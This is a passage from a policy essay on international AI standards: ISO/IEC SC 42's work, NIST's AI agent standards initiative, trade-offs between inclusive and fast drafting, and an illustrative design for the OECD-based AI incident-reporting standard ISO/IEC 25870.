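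In the proposal's defence, power may move to these groups anyway. If SC 42 spent three years choosing the 1,000 attempts, attackers would have found new methods by then, and developers would probably already be using the institute's test. Researchers in Tanzania could also adapt a published method to Swahili much sooner than they could get an ISO standard amended. And many countries have little influence over the text in ISO's own committees.

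A standards body could keep some control by setting conditions for the specifications that developers use to meet its standard. The standard on patients' records could require tests in every language the company sells the agent in, and leave the pass mark to health regulators. The institute would have to publish its method, name its funders and answer comments from any national body. It could keep the exact attempts secret so developers could not train agents to pass. SC 42 would recognise the specification for one year at a time, and recognition would lapse if the institute stopped updating it.

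The institute could still change the attempts every month. But an industry group might ignore the conditions if developers were willing to use its tests without ISO's recognition. The conditions would therefore be effective mainly where a law or a large customer required companies to follow the standard.

### Standards for AI agents

Work on AI agents is already under way outside the formal standards bodies. In 2025 the ITU reported that no formal standard covered how agents communicate with each other, how they use outside tools securely, or what limits should apply to agents that modify themselves. Two protocols developed elsewhere, Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, showed how agents could work together and exchange information. Researchers had also published an early method for measuring how groups of agents behave, because existing tests can miss risks that appear only when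 agents interact.

Companies have commercial reasons to make their agents compatible, so progress on protocols doesn't mean that safety standards will soon follow. But if millions of agents adopt a protocol that can't show who is responsible for each agent, adding that feature later will mean changing all of them.

In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols, and research agents' security and identity. NIST also plans to look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines, according to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page (2026).

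The research on identity could be especially useful. A pharmacy that receives an order from an agent needs to know which patient the agent acts for and whether the patient authorised the order. The new ITU group on agents' identities is working on a similar problem. If American companies and the ITU settle on different methods, an agent might be able to prove its identity in Chicago but not in Seoul.

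NIST is open about the national interest behind its programme, which includes "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". It invited comments but set short deadlines. Someone who heard about the programme at its launch on 17 February had 20 days to answer questions on agent security and 44 days to comment on a paper about identity, whereas ISO and IEC allow at least 56 days for comments on a committee draft. A bank in New York could meet NIST's deadlines much more easily than a consumer group in Jakarta that had to translate the paper first.

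### Does inclusion slow drafting?

Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said efforts to include more people had slowed the work. Many participants could not attend regularly, so new people kept joining and reopening questions the group had nearly settled. Some newcomers also misunderstood the procedure. The account is plausible and comes from people who know the process, but the study did not compare drafting times between more and less inclusive groups.

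The interviewees' explanation suggests that irregular attendance is much of the problem. A delegate with funding for the whole project does not have to ask in month 20 what the group decided in month 6. For people who join late, the group could keep a short record of each decision and the options it rejected. A newcomer could then reopen a decision by presenting new evidence or speaking for people the group had not heard from. For example, if the group had agreed to test medical agents only in English, a late objection from a Swahili speaker would be worth a month's delay.

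The Directives are stricter about attendance. A working group's convenor must report persistently inactive experts, and the central office removes them for at least a year unless their national body gives a satisfactory answer. This keeps the membership list accurate, but it will affect unpaid delegates most.

How quickly a standards body works probably depends more on how many people must agree than on how many can comment. The 13 experts who drafted the EU's code of practice took comments from far more people than JTC 21 had members, and still finished much sooner. A standards body can therefore consult many people and still work quickly if it lets a small, well-chosen group decide.

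AI can help a standards body review comments faster. In their paper on anticipatory governance, Perset and colleagues describe governments using AI tools to process and translate consultation responses and to moderate discussions. A committee with 5,000 comments could save weeks this way, but someone would still have to check that the AI's summary had not left out any comment that identified a serious fault.

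Supporters of inclusion reply that leaving people out only postpones the delay, because those excluded may later dispute the standard or refuse to use it. The "dolphin-safe" tuna case offers some support, since that definition lost standing in trade law because it came from an invitation-only agreement. The European Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act is weaker evidence. It led to a second standard, but exclusion does not explain this, because European countries had been able to help write the first.

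Suppose wider participation adds six months to a project, and a later dispute would take 18 months to resolve. Participation then saves time on average only if it reduces the chance of a dispute by more than 33 percentage points, for example from 50% to below 17%. That is a large reduction, so a committee that cares only about speed will often prefer a small group. The case for a larger group rests mainly on fairness and better standards. Patients would also have no standard during the extra six months, which is a good reason to publish a provisional text in the meantime.

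### The OECD's incident-reporting framework

A standard for reporting AI incidents would draw on all five OECD elements, and SC 42 is already writing one. SC 42's standard is based on a common reporting form that Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They found 88 possible items in four sources: the OECD's incidents monitor, a separate AI incidents database, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a portal on product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three and added 19 that covered important gaps, such as how many people an incident affected.

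Seven of the resulting 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection with the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and its developer are optional. Leaving these optional helps a patient who doesn't know which model a clinic uses, but two complete reports of the same fault could be impossible to match.

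The OECD wanted countries to agree on a common form for reporting AI incidents before each designed its own, because aligning the forms later would be expensive. According to BSI's proposal for the standard, *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, more than 60 experts worked on the form from 2023, and the 44 countries of the Global Partnership on AI approved it by consensus. The OECD paper's acknowledgements name officials from Brazil, India and Mexico, but none from an African government.

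SC 42 started the project, ISO/IEC 25870, in July 2025 at the OECD's request. Garris, the project's editor, gives a target date of October 2027 in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* and says the working draft has grown to 36 items. If SC 42 meets that date, the form will become a standard nearly five years after the OECD started its work.

The standard will define the contents of a report, but not who must report, when, or to whom. Governments will have to decide that before the form can bring in many reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven dimensions of a reporting system, including its policy goal. A regulator that wants early warnings might ask for quick, incomplete reports, while one that wants to punish companies would need stronger evidence. A report on this form would not prove that an AI system caused the harm,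 as BSI notes, so an authority would still have to investigate.

### The five elements in one standard

The following design builds on the real project but is only an illustration, not SC 42's plan.

The committee begins with guiding values. It decides that the form exists to prevent harm from recurring, and turns this into specific rules: people can report without technical knowledge, near misses count as incidents (as they already do in SC 42's draft), and nobody publishes the name of a person who was harmed.

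Experts from any participating country can help with the drafting, including regulators who will receive the reports, companies that will file them, and people who run existing incident databases. ISO also pays six delegates from patients', workers' and consumers' groups for the whole project, with at least one each from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Before drafting starts, the drafting group asks 50 people who have experienced or handled an incident to fill in the OECD's form, and notes where they get stuck.

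The standard has a fixed core of 11 items. Seven are the OECD's mandatory items, and the other four are the date, country, system and developer, for which "unknown" is an acceptable answer. The core also contains the severity scale and the main types of harm, because deciding what counts as serious is a value judgment. Only a full revision, with a vote of all national bodies, can change the core.

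An updatable annex lists what will go out of date sooner, such as the tasks AI systems perform, their levels of autonomy and the ways they fail. It also matches the items to other reporting rules, including those under the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI, so that a company can reuse its answers. SC 42's drafters have already examined both laws for this kind of overlap.

A panel of nine maintains the annex. Three members come from regulators, three from companies that develop or use AI, and three from groups that represent people who have been harmed. Adding an entry takes six votes, so no group of three can block it. Any five national bodies can stop a change during a six-week comment period and send it to the full committee. The panel never deletes an entry or changes its meaning, so that researchers can compare old reports with new ones.

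Strategic intelligence comes from the reports. Every three months, the panel examines reports marked "other" on one of the lists. If at least 20 reports from three or more countries describe the same kind of event, the panel must consider a new entry. For example, 24 reports from India, Kenya and Spain might describe a patient's AI agent giving a pharmacy's agent the wrong dose. The OECD's form can record that several AI systems interacted, but it has no category for this kind of failure. The panel takes 12 weeks to complete an entry, with four for drafting, six for comments and two for voting.

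A threshold of 20 reports could miss rare or slow harms, so the panel also reviews the annex once a year and acts immediately after any disaster that cannot be described on the form.

International co-operation begins with authorities exchanging the core items, without personal details. People in a country with no suitable authority can report to a regional body, or to the OECD's incidents monitor once it accepts public submissions.

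For agile regulation, the committee publishes a provisional form and tries it out before finishing the standard.

| Months after approval | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | The group writes a draft, and regulators test it on past incidents |
| 7–12 | Members have eight weeks to comment, then vote on a technical specification |
| 13–21 | Volunteer countries use the form, and the panel updates the annex every quarter |
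| 22–30 | National bodies hold the 12-week enquiry vote and the six-week final vote, and ISO publishes the standard |
| 66 | The committee completes its first review of the core, three years after publication |

SC 42's timetable allows 27 months from the start of the project to publication. Compared with that timetable, this design would deliver the finished standard three months later but give regulators a usable provisional form 15 months earlier. Countries that adopt the provisional form may resist changes to the core, so the committee should tell them at the start which items are still open.
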